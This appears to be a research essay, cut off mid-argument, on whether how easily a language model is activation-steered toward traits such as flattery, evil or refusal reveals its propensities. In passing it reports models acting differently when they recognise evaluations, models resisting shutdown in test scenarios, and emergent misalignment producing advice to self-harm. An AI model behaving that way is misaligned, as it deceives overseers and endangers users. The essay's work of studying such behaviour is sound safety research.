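# Comparing how easily language models can be steered as a measure of their propensities

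## Steering, propensity and the proposed link between them

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal computations while it runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. Researchers use it to push models toward or away from traits such as sycophancy, deception and an "evil" persona. Some of these traits are far easier to steer than others, which raises the question of whether ease of steering is evidence of how a model behaves without steering.

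Suppose two chat models, A and B, each flatter the user in about 2 of every 100 replies. A researcher then steers both toward flattery. Model A flatters in half its replies under weak steering, while model B needs steering three times as strong to reach the same rate. Without steering, the two models flatter about equally often on the test, so the claim that A is more inclined to flatter has to be a prediction about situations the test left out, such as long conversations or users who fish for praise. That prediction might be right, but inferring it from the strength of steering required takes several assumptions, and most of them are easy to make without noticing.

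### How steering works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second part, which combines and enriches what is already there (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). Each layer adds its result to the vector it received. The running total is the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

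Many interpretability researchers think of the residual stream as organised by directions, each standing for some feature of the text or of the reply in progress. Drop a perpendicular from the current activation onto a direction, and the place where it lands indicates how strongly that feature is present. If flattery has such a direction, then moving the activation along it during generation should produce more flattery. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher uses in this way. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, write the operation as

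h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and ‖v‖ is its length. μ is the average length of the model's activations at that layer, and c is the steering strength, so c = 0.1 means a push one tenth as long as a typical activation. Other papers measure the push in other units.

### Computing a persona vector

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and later papers follow it with small changes. For flattery it would go like this:

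1. Write a description of the trait, a set of instructions that call for it and a set that call for its opposite.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both sets. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait, and the researcher throws out answers that did not follow their instructions.
3. Record the activations at one layer for every remaining answer. Average them over the tokens of the answer, then over all the flattering answers and, separately, over all the unflattering ones.
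4. Subtract the unflattering average from the flattering one.

For example, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, computed a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. They combined 50 moral dilemmas with five altruistic and five selfish prompt prefixes to make 500 prompts. They kept only pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored below 50, then took the difference between the two groups' mean activations at layer 20 of 28.

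Subtraction cancels whatever the two groups of answers share, such as topic and language, but leaves any systematic differences, which may include more than the trait. If flattering answers also run longer and use more exclamation marks, the vector will partly reflect those differences too. A common check is to steer with a matched random direction (a random vector of the same length as the steering vector) and measure how much behaviour changes. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers models on sycophancy, uses ten such vectors as its reference.

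Strong steering also degrades a model's output. At high steering strengths, Sun and Zhang's model gave reasons that did not match its choices and occasionally switched between English and Chinese. Researchers therefore also score coherence, meaning whether the output is still fluent and relevant enough to count as behaviour.

### Training stages, fine-tuning and judges

Comparisons of steerability often use copies of one model from different points in its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining adds 100 billion more, chosen to strengthen code, maths and general knowledge, and a further stage teaches the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which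 continues text but has not been trained as an assistant.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Preference training then uses pairs of better and worse answers. In its common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers adjust the weights to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for answers that pass a check, such as a correct sum or code that runs. The Olmo developers released checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, from every stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists two more families with a public checkpoint after each post-training stage, OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, though Apertus puts a round of reinforcement learning before DPO.

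Anyone with a model's weights can train it further on a small dataset. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, does this with little compute. It freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them, which is the product of two narrow matrices whose shared width is the rank. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use rank 32 in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* and report that others have changed a model's character with rank 1. A rank-1 correction can shift the output of the matrix it modifies along only one direction, which makes it much like a steering vector.

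Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. The model's answers to prompts unrelated to programming then included advice to users to electrocute themselves and calls for the eradication of humanity. Domingues and colleagues count a case only if the behaviour lies outside the training domain and does not come from a general loss of ability. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona already latent in the model, along a direction that researchers can steer. Others are based on the intent that the training data implies, or on the training process itself. Models also vary a lot in susceptibility. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models.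 If the persona explanation is right, a model's response to an "evil" vector might help predict whether it is susceptible, which is one of the better reasons to study steerability.

Researchers measure almost all of these behaviours with a judge model, a language model that scores answers against a written rubric. Domingues and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 on a behaviour scale where 100 is fully aligned. These cut-offs are conventions, and Gupta and colleagues, whose work they cite, got substantially different rates when they rescored the same outputs with different judges and thresholds. Domingues and colleagues therefore use two judges and calculate the change after fine-tuning separately for each, because the same score may not mean the same thing from both judges.

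### Propensity, and what steering measures instead

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. More exactly, a propensity is how likely a model is to show a behaviour, without intervention, in the situations of interest. No test contains all of those situations.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, treat a propensity as a hidden position on a scale. One test item offers $10 for certain, $30 with 50% probability or $500 with 1% probability. The second option is best, with an expected value of $15 against $10 and $5, but an overcautious system would take the certain $10 and a reckless one would take the 1% chance of $500. Each item has a range of propensity levels that lead to success, and they estimate a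 system's position from its pattern of successes over many items. They object to the usual practice of reporting one average rate, because it depends on the mix of situations in the test and can reflect a lack of ability or a habit of refusing rather than a tendency.

Even so, the average rate is the most direct evidence available. For the unsteered model, this is the baseline rate, which is easy to confuse with two other quantities. One is the model's position along the vector, meaning how far its activations lie toward the flattering side without steering. The other is its response to steering, which can be described by its steerability or its steering threshold. Steerability is how much the behaviour changes for a given steering strength, and the steering threshold is the strength at which the behaviour reaches a set level, such as half of replies. In the opening example, A and B have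 the same baseline rate, A's threshold is a third of B's, and nobody has yet measured their positions.

Sun and Zhang measured all of these for altruism. In the Dictator Game, where one player divides $100 and the other has no say, the unsteered model gave away $15 on average. With a steering coefficient of 3, it gave as much as $55. To measure position, they projected the model's activations onto the altruism vector. Altruistic prompts raised the projection, while selfish prompts left it about the same as with no prefix, so selfishness may not simply be the opposite of altruism in the model's activations.

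Different measures of a model's response to steering can disagree. In a game about making amends, raising the steering coefficient from 0 to 5 tripled the judge's altruism ratings but increased the money offered by only half. In several games, a forgiveness vector made the model's explanations more forgiving but its choices less forgiving. Similarly, a researcher who steers toward flattery and counts compliments could be measuring the wrong behavior if the worry is that the model will approve bad plans.

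### Why anyone would want a steering measure

Measuring how often a rare behaviour occurs takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, but after 10,000 attempts per request it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. It also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first but less safe after 1,000 samples per request. Under the standard test for comparing two proportions (5% significance, 80% power), it takes about 235,000 replies from each model to distinguish one that misbehaves once in 10,000 replies from one that does so twice. Measuring a steering curve might take a few hundred replies.

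Researchers can also design prompts to bring the behaviour out. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their tests and had to modify them until some appeared. They warn that this can become circular. If researchers keep adjusting a scenario that includes a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, removing the threat will tend to lower the rate of misbehaviour through regression to the mean alone.

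Another problem is that models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into the two kinds. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This could distort results in either direction, since a model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The paper also cites a finding that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. It is still unclear how much this matters. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes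 that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of how behaviour changed.

Steering only partly avoids this problem. It acts on the model's internals, so it does not rely on the prompt to bring out the behaviour, but the steered model still reads the same test prompt. If the model suppresses flattery because it recognises a test, the steering has to overcome that suppression as well. The measured threshold then reflects both the model's propensity to flatter and its reaction to being tested.

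### From an easy push to an inclination

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, come close to explicitly inferring propensity from steerability. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, found hallucination, power seeking and sycophancy among the easiest to amplify, and suggested that misalignment behaviours are "primitive" drives in the model. Their evidence compares behaviours within one model, so it cannot be used to rank models. It is also weaker than their wording suggests. Misalignment behaviours averaged 71.3 out of 100 under steering, against 69.4 when the same model was instructed to show them, and personality traits averaged 90.8 under steering. Steering also cut average coherence from about 88 to 49.3. An incoherent model will state falsehoods, and a judge may well score those as hallucination.

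If model A starts to flatter under weaker steering than model B, we need a chain of four assumptions to conclude that A is more inclined to flatter.

The vectors must pick out the same trait in both models. Each vector comes from its own model's answers, and definitions of the trait also vary between papers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines sycophancy as praise and agreement, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues define it as agreement with the user whether or not the user is correct. A vector built on the narrower definition might have little effect on how much a model compliments the user. Even under one definition, the underlying mechanism can differ between models. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a behaviour that appears as an ordinary persona direction in one model can act as a safety-sensitive policy in another, where the standard method fails to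 recover it.

The steering applied to each model must be the same size by some relevant measure. Activations have larger norms in some models than in others, so the same coefficient can be a small change in one model and a large change in another.

Both models must be measured on the same scale, with the same test prompts, judge and cut-off, and both must produce coherent output. If B's replies become incoherent before half of them are flattering, B has no threshold to compare.

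The comparison also assumes that a model's response to steering reflects its inclinations. This assumption is the most open to doubt. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a similar problem in ordinary testing. When a carefully built scenario gets a model to resist shutdown, the model may have a propensity for self-preservation, or the right scenario could push it into any behaviour. They propose varying the threat and checking whether the model's behaviour changes with it. The natural equivalent for steering is to push models A and B along random directions and toward unrelated traits. If A changes under weak steering in every case, its low threshold for flattery shows that it is easy to steer in general.

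Suppose A passes that check and is easy to steer towards flattery in particular. The reason could still be just that A represents flattery more cleanly than B does, perhaps because A's developers trained it to recognise flattery and avoid it. A would then have a low threshold and a low propensity, the opposite of what one would infer from the threshold.

Careful experimental design can ensure that models are steered toward the same trait, with equal strength, and measured on the same scale. Testing whether their responses to steering track their propensities requires a comparison with unsteered behaviour, preferably across many models. This comparison needs relatively few samples for common behaviours, but for rare ones it needs the very large samples that steering was meant to avoid.

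## What ease of steering measures: baseline, slope and threshold

A model can be easy to steer because it was already close to showing the behaviour, or because each unit of steering moves it a long way. Either can produce a low steering threshold, and simple algebra shows how different the starting points of two models with the same threshold can be.

### A straight line in log-odds

If a model shows a behaviour in a fraction p of its replies, the odds of the behaviour are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 10% about −2.2 and a rate of 1% about −4.6. Percentages run out at 0 and 100, but log-odds have no limits, so the same push can add the same amount wherever a model starts. The simplest model of steering assumes that it does:

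log-odds of the behaviour = a + b · c

Here c is the steering strength. The baseline a is the log-odds with no steering, which is just the baseline rate on another scale. The sensitivity b is how much each unit of steering adds. The behaviour reaches half of replies when the log-odds are zero, so the steering threshold is

c₅₀ = −a / b

For a rare behaviour, a is negative and the threshold is positive. The threshold is low if a is close to zero, meaning the model was already inclined to the behaviour, or if b is large.

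In the flattery example at the start, models A and B both flattered in about 2% of replies, so a is about −3.9 for both. Since A's threshold is a third of B's, A's b must be three times as large, and the whole difference is in sensitivity. If the two models had the same b but different baselines, their thresholds would rank them correctly by baseline rate. Inferring inclination from thresholds therefore assumes that b is about the same in both models.

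In a second invented example, both numbers differ between the models. Model A has a = −6 and b = 12, and model B has a = −4 and b = 5.

| Steering strength | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| 0.3 | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 97% | 50% |

A is less inclined to the behaviour than B, which shows it about seven times as often without steering. But A is easier to steer, with a threshold of 0.5 compared with 0.8 for B. The curves cross where −6 + 12c = −4 + 5c, at a strength of about 0.29, where both models show the behaviour about 7% of the time.

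Which model is easier to steer depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 5% of replies instead of half, B reaches it with less steering than A (0.21 against 0.25). In 300 unsteered replies from each model, the behaviour would turn up about five times in B and probably once or never in A. This direct test takes little compute and would usually rank the two models correctly, whereas the steering test with a threshold of half ranked them incorrectly.

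### What the baseline and the sensitivity depend on

Some theory and data support the straight line. Suppose the later layers compute the probability of a behaviour roughly as a logistic classifier would, by measuring how far the activation lies along one direction, adding an offset and converting the result into a probability. Moving the activation a given distance along that direction then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) derive the formula this way in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They test it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions about whether a given statement was something the model would say. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two forms of moral nihilism. The predicted probabilities correlated at 0.98 with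 the model's actual ones at steering strengths left out of the fit. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) had earlier given a theoretical bound with the same baseline-plus-slope form and an extra error term.

The same experiments show that the baseline a depends on the prompt as well as the model. Bigelow and colleagues also put up to 128 example answers in the persona's character in the prompt. These examples raised the log-odds, and their effect added to that of steering. A suggestive prompt therefore lowers a model's threshold without changing its weights, its steering vector or its sensitivity. Two labs that use different test prompts can get different thresholds for the same model.

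The sensitivity b depends on the vector as well as the model. In the version of the formula in *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), b measures how well the steering vector lines up with the direction the model uses for the behaviour. On a psychopathy classification task, for example, Gemma-2-9B scored 50% without steering, 53% with a difference-of-means vector (the standard recipe for persona vectors), and 97% with a vector the researchers trained for the purpose. Someone who had only the difference-of-means vector might have concluded that Gemma was barely steerable toward psychopathy.

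Bigelow and colleagues had the same difficulty with phi-4-mini-instruct, on which steering had no clear effect. They could not tell whether the model represents these traits non-linearly, barely represents them, or represents them along a direction that their vectors missed. We would learn much about the model's character only if the second explanation were true, and even then we would learn about what the model represents rather than what it tends to do.

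### Potency, efficacy and headroom

Pharmacologists have a similar problem when they compare drugs, and some steering researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. Potency is where the response curve sits along the dose axis, and efficacy is how high it rises. A potent drug can have an effect at a tiny dose but never relieve more than mild pain.

The straight line in log-odds leaves no room for differences in efficacy, because every curve eventually reaches 100%. A four-parameter logistic curve does:

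rate = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−b(c − m)))

The midpoint m is the steering strength at which the rate of the behaviour is halfway between its floor and ceiling, which may not be 50% of replies. Suppose steering raises the rate from 0% to a ceiling of 40% in one model, with a midpoint of 0.3, and from 0% to 100% in another, with a midpoint of 0.6. Steering is more potent on the first model, but the behaviour never appears in half of its replies, so the model has no threshold by the usual definition.

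Floors and ceilings also distort comparisons between equally sensitive models, which matters when researchers compare training stages or model families. If steering adds 2.5 to the log-odds of a behaviour, a model that starts at 2% gains 18 percentage points, one that starts at 50% gains 42, and one that starts at 90% gains only 9, because it has little headroom between its baseline rate and the top of the scale. Similarly, if a model refuses only 20% of requests, steering can lower its refusal rate by at most 20 points. Bigelow and colleagues found that with enough in-character examples in the prompt, the behaviour was near its maximum at every steering strength. If anything, a small effect near the ceiling suggests a strong inclination.

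### Curves that bend, peak and collapse

The logistic curve describes moderate steering well, but stronger steering changes the shape. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives the best theoretical account of why. It analyses a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly, and treats a concept as a set of words. In this setting, the paper proves that the total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger. The probability of most individual words instead rises, peaks and then falls, until a handful of words dominate. The steering strength at which a word peaks varies with the prompt.

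Steering also increases the model's prediction error. When the steering strength is near zero, this increase is proportional to the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the added error. In real transformers the error eventually levels off because a normalisation step rescales the activations before the output layer. Once the steering vector is much larger than everything else in the activations, the output no longer depends on the prompt. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models very hard toward sycophancy, the most probable next words included "brilliant", "superior" and "impeccable", whatever the user had asked.

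They tested the predictions on eleven models and used a judge model to decide whether each completion showed the concept. The curves were mostly S-shaped. Exceptions occurred when punctuation became the most probable next token and the text degenerated.

Bas and Novak, who compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, found a much larger decline. As they increased the steering coefficient from 1 to 20, trait expression typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at 20. Misalignment behaviours and personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner than personas such as pirates. A minority of behaviours, mostly to do with formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

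This need not contradict the theory, which tracks the probability of concept words, whereas a judge reads whole replies. A string of flattering adjectives scores high on the first measure but may score low on the second. Summarising the curve with a straight line can mislead, however. Over Bas and Novak's full range, most personas had a negative slope, which would imply that steering toward the trait reduces it. The location of the peak also depends on the steering vector as well as the model. For a "vegan" persona, steering with vectors computed from more examples kept improving up to higher coefficients.

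Xu and colleagues try to measure steering's effect on a trait separately from the damage it does to the model's output. They take a fixed pair of answers to each question, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite, and record the probability the model gives to each. The ratio of these probabilities measures preference, and their sum measures what they call utility, which is roughly whether the model still produces sensible answers. Preference log-odds rise linearly under weak steering, then bend and flatten as steering gets stronger. Utility is highest near zero steering and declines in both directions. Xu and colleagues explain the bend by supposing that strong steering pushes activations outside the region that the later layers were trained to handle. Their equation fits most of the curves very closely (R² above 0.95), but it has nine adjustable parameters, so the fit is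 only modest support for the explanation. The linear section near zero is the more useful finding, because the simple model's interpretation of a and b holds there.

Agents can respond in stranger ways. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered one model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, on 50 agent tasks and found three differently shaped curves:

- Steering toward autonomy gave a smooth inverted U. At a multiplier of 2, requests for the user's help fell from 1.04 per task to 0.12 and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. Above 5, the model made no tool calls at all.
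- Steering toward eagerness to use tools backfired before it worked. At 2, the share of tasks with no tool calls rose from 38% to 58%. At 3, the model made 4.26 calls per task, against 1.34 without steering, and most were web searches.
- Steering toward persistence or risk-taking only suppressed activity.

The risk vector made the model ask for help less often because the model was doing less of everything. A researcher who counted only requests for help would have mistaken this for successful steering.

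Dropping the broken replies does not solve the problem, because the replies that remain may be the ones that steering affected least. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) steers models toward gratitude and a feeling of lacking control. At the highest strength, usable output fell to 72% and 77%, and the scores describe only those usable replies. Replies that are degraded but still usable also complicate the measurement. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) reports that replies became vaguer instead of colder at the strongest setting. Comparisons should therefore report how coherent each model still is at its threshold.

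### One vector in two settings

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) shows most clearly that a single number cannot describe the difference between two response curves. The study steers models toward more or less refusal in two settings, keeping the model and steering vector the same. In the chat setting, the model answers a request directly. In the agent setting, it gets the same request inside a ReAct scaffold, a loop in which a model reasons, calls tools and reads the results.

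Pinto's previous study summarised the difference with a gain ratio, which is the change in behaviour in the agent setting divided by the change in the chat setting, at one steering strength. A model with a ratio above 1 was an "amplifier", and one with a ratio below 1 was an "attenuator". The new study measures the whole curve in both settings, using 200 requests and at least five strengths, and compares the fitted midpoints. Six combinations of model and steering direction passed its validity checks.

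| Model and direction of steering | Chat midpoint | Agent midpoint | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B, less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B, more refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |

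Each model has its own unit of steering strength, so only the last column is comparable across rows. Llama needed about a fifth more steering as an agent than in chat. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear difference, and the other three models needed less steering as agents than in chat.

Pinto then calculated the old gain ratio at every strength for the five combinations available when that part of the analysis was fixed, which left out Gemma. All five amplified at one strength (a ratio above 1) and attenuated at another (a ratio below 1). For Qwen2.5-7B steered toward refusal, the ratio ranged from 10.05 down to 0.84, and for Llama it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. The shape of the curves explains most of this variation. If the agent curve starts to rise first, the ratio is very large at low strengths because the chat behaviour has barely changed. Once both curves are near their ceilings, the ratio is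 close to 1 regardless of how they rose.

Opposite shifts in the midpoint can therefore produce almost the same gain ratio. Llama's ratio was 1.00 at a strength of 9, and Qwen2.5-7B's was 1.04 at a strength of 53, with overlapping confidence intervals. But in the agent setting, Llama's midpoint had moved up by 1.0 while Qwen's had moved down by 12.4. Pinto found this pair by searching 80 pairings. Nine had overlapping intervals, and all nine involved Llama, the only model with a clear upward shift. The example doesn't show how often opposite shifts produce similar ratios.

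A model's starting position along a vector is a poor guide to its threshold, even when only the prompt changes. Pinto tested whether starting position explained why the midpoints moved, using a formula that predicts the steering needed from starting position and activation size. The formula failed in three of the five combinations. For example, Llama's unsteered activations pointed away from refusal in both settings, but less so in the agent setting (a cosine of −0.18, against −0.33 in chat). The formula predicted that Llama would need only about 60% as much steering in the agent setting as in chat, but it needed 121% as much.

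The largest upward shift in the raw results was an artefact. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B toward refusal, the agent's response was close to its maximum at a strength of 30, although only 23% of replies were coherent. At 43, the response had dropped to zero and only 2 of 200 replies were coherent. The fitting procedure treated these results as a falling curve and put its midpoint at 37.1, a strength Pinto never tested, which produced an apparent upward shift of 20.4. The point where the observed responses crossed one half implied a downward shift of 3.6. A validity rule fixed in advance excluded the case, and its exclusion somewhat weakens Pinto's claim that shifts go both ways.

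Pinto had also registered predictions before seeing the data, and several were wrong. The previous study had failed to get a gain ratio for three model families, but Pinto could calculate one for every combination by using a wider range of strengths, so the models themselves were not the cause of the failure. Pinto also expected a single gain ratio to be compatible with no shift in the midpoint in all three cases where the check was possible, but this held in only two. The most instructive wrong prediction was based on a measurement taken before the model generates any text, which had ranked the shifts of four models perfectly, and then of five. Pinto used it to predict that Gemma-3-12B would shift upward, by more than any other model after normalisation, but Gemma shifted clearly downward. A perfect correlation between steerability and behaviour across five models may therefore not extend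 to other models.

The positive results have weaknesses too. Under a stricter rule about which steering strengths to include, the confidence interval for Llama's shift just includes zero. The chat prompt also contained an instruction to comply that the agent prompt lacked, so the agent scaffold may not account for the whole difference.

Pinto's study compares settings within a model, so it gives no evidence about which of these models is more inclined to refuse. The argument about gain ratios also applies between models, because it holds for any pair of curves. In the invented example, A's increase divided by B's is 0.8 at a strength of 0.2, 3.0 at 0.5 and 1.4 at 1. Thresholds are also unstable. If the same model and vector can have midpoints of 33 in chat and 21 as an agent, a ranking of models by threshold in chat may not hold for agents. Comparing models is harder in one respect, because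 Pinto could keep the vector and the unit of strength fixed, which is usually impossible across models.

### Which summary answers which question

Researchers usually reduce a response curve to one of four numbers: the effect at one steering strength, the slope, the threshold or the area under the curve. The values for the two invented models are as follows.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
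| Increase at strength 0.2 | 2.4 points | 2.9 points |
| Increase at strength 0.5 | 50 points | 16 points |
| Slope in log-odds | 12 | 5 |
| Threshold for half of replies | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average rate, strengths 0 to 0.25 | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Average rate, strengths 0 to 1 | 50% | 26% |

The effect at one strength is the right measure for someone who plans to steer at that strength, perhaps in a product. It is a poor guide to the effect at other strengths, and it is badly distorted by headroom, which is how far the behavior can still move from its baseline.

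The slope measures sensitivity. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) introduced the most common version, which defines steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to the difference between the model's raw scores for two possible answers, across seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. With only two answers available, this difference is the log-odds, so the slope estimates b and doesn't depend on the baseline. It is therefore a good measure of how well a vector works, but it doesn't measure inclination. A slope in percentage points does depend on the baseline. At zero steering, B's rate rises three times as fast as A's, even though B's sensitivity is less than half as great, because B starts higher up the curve.

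An average slope can also hide differences between prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the same slope but separately reports the share of samples that steering pushes in the wrong direction.

The threshold measures how much interference a model can take before the behaviour becomes common. This is useful if the concern is an attacker with access to the weights, or fine-tuning that happens to push activations the same way. Using the threshold as evidence of inclination requires a separate estimate of b.

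The area under the curve, which is equivalent to the average rate over a range of strengths, avoids relying on a single point, but the choice of range can decide the result. In the table, B is ahead over the narrow range and A is ahead over the wide one. Pinto found a similar reversal in real data. On the same replies, Llama was a slight attenuator by area (0.97) but an amplifier by its effect at the highest strength (1.11).

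Only the baseline rate measures how the models behave without steering. Inferring it from any summary of the steered part of the curve requires assumptions about the curve's shape. The slope, the threshold and the area also depend on the unit of steering strength, which is assumed to be the same for both models in the invented example.

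## Making the push comparable across models

To compare real models, a researcher has to choose a direction to push in, a unit for the size of the push and a layer to apply it at. Each choice can change which model looks easier to steer.

### Direction

A steering vector from one model has no meaning in an unrelated model. The two models' activations may have different numbers of entries, and even if they have the same number, nothing in training makes the hundredth entry represent the same thing in both.

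Researchers can try to translate a steering vector from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran the same neutral texts through Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, fitted linear maps between the models' activations, and used the maps to translate vectors for truthfulness and sentiment. A translated vector had between 44% and 93% of the effect of the target model's own vector. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reports a loss of 5.6 points on its faithfulness scale, averaged across layers. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), vectors that switch the language of a reply transferred well for some languages and badly for others. Two other papers transfer vectors within a model family: *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) maps them from a smaller model to a larger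 one, and *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moves them from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version.

Translation is a poor way to compare steerability, though it is useful for steering a new model with little effort. If a translated flattery vector works half as well in Gemma as in Llama, Gemma may be harder to push, or the map may have lost part of the vector. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on texts about the concepts, so the maps probably caused some of the loss.

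*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) notes that the usual practice is to extract a separate vector in each model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, for example, does so for 53 traits. Even with the same extraction method, the vectors may capture different facets of a trait. If one model flatters by gushing and another by agreeing, their flattery vectors push toward different behaviors. The facet matters even within one model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who trace persona vectors through pretraining, built an "evil" vector from character descriptions, and it raised the trait score by 21.5 points in dialogue but only 6.7 in narration. A model that refuses to supply evil examples may not yield a usable vector.

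The recipe for extracting vectors can also work better on some models than on others. In Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment, directions partway between the difference of means and a trained classifier's direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, depending on the model. Two models with similar difference-of-means results could therefore differ quite a lot under a better recipe. The advantage shrank or vanished when the vectors came from the same kind of text that was being steered, so a mismatch between the two kinds of text may have caused most of it.

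Models in one lineage, such as a base model and its fine-tuned descendants, are easier to compare because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and tends to leave the coordinates of the activation space roughly unchanged. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) subtracted the base model's average activation from that of an SFT checkpoint of Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts that contained no cue to the answer. Adding the resulting vector to the base model raised the rate at which it caved to a cue from 0.18 to 0.87 on held-out items. Adding a random vector of about the same length left the rate at 0.18.

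Within a lineage, a researcher can reuse one vector for every checkpoint or extract a new one each time. Reusing the vector holds the direction fixed, so any change in the response comes from the model. But if training has moved the model's representation of flattery, the old vector no longer matches it, and the newer checkpoint looks more resistant than it is. Extracting a new vector each time follows the representation while keeping the questions, instructions and scoring fixed. But the vector then changes along with the model, and a checkpoint may look more steerable just because its vector is less noisy.

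A later checkpoint should be tested with both the old vector and a new one made with the same recipe. If only the new vector works, the representation has probably moved. If neither works, it is more plausible that the model resists steering, though the recipe might also have stopped working.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Even for a single model, behaviour does not determine the steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, call this non-identifiability and give a short argument for it. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately J·v, where the matrix J describes how each output score responds to each entry of the activation. If some vector v₀ has no effect on the output, then J·v₀ = 0 and

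J·(v + v₀) = J·v

The vector v + v₀ points in a different direction from v but steers identically.

This matters for thresholds because the combined vector is longer. If v₀ is perpendicular to v and just as long, their sum is √2 times as long as v. The steering threshold, which is the length of the push needed to get the same behaviour, then rises by 41% even though the model hasn't changed.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments support the argument only in part. They built two vectors for each of five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one as a difference of means and the other as the direction along which activations varied most. The cosines between the two versions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one. Yet the outputs they produced differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Two vectors that both had very little effect would give the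 same result.

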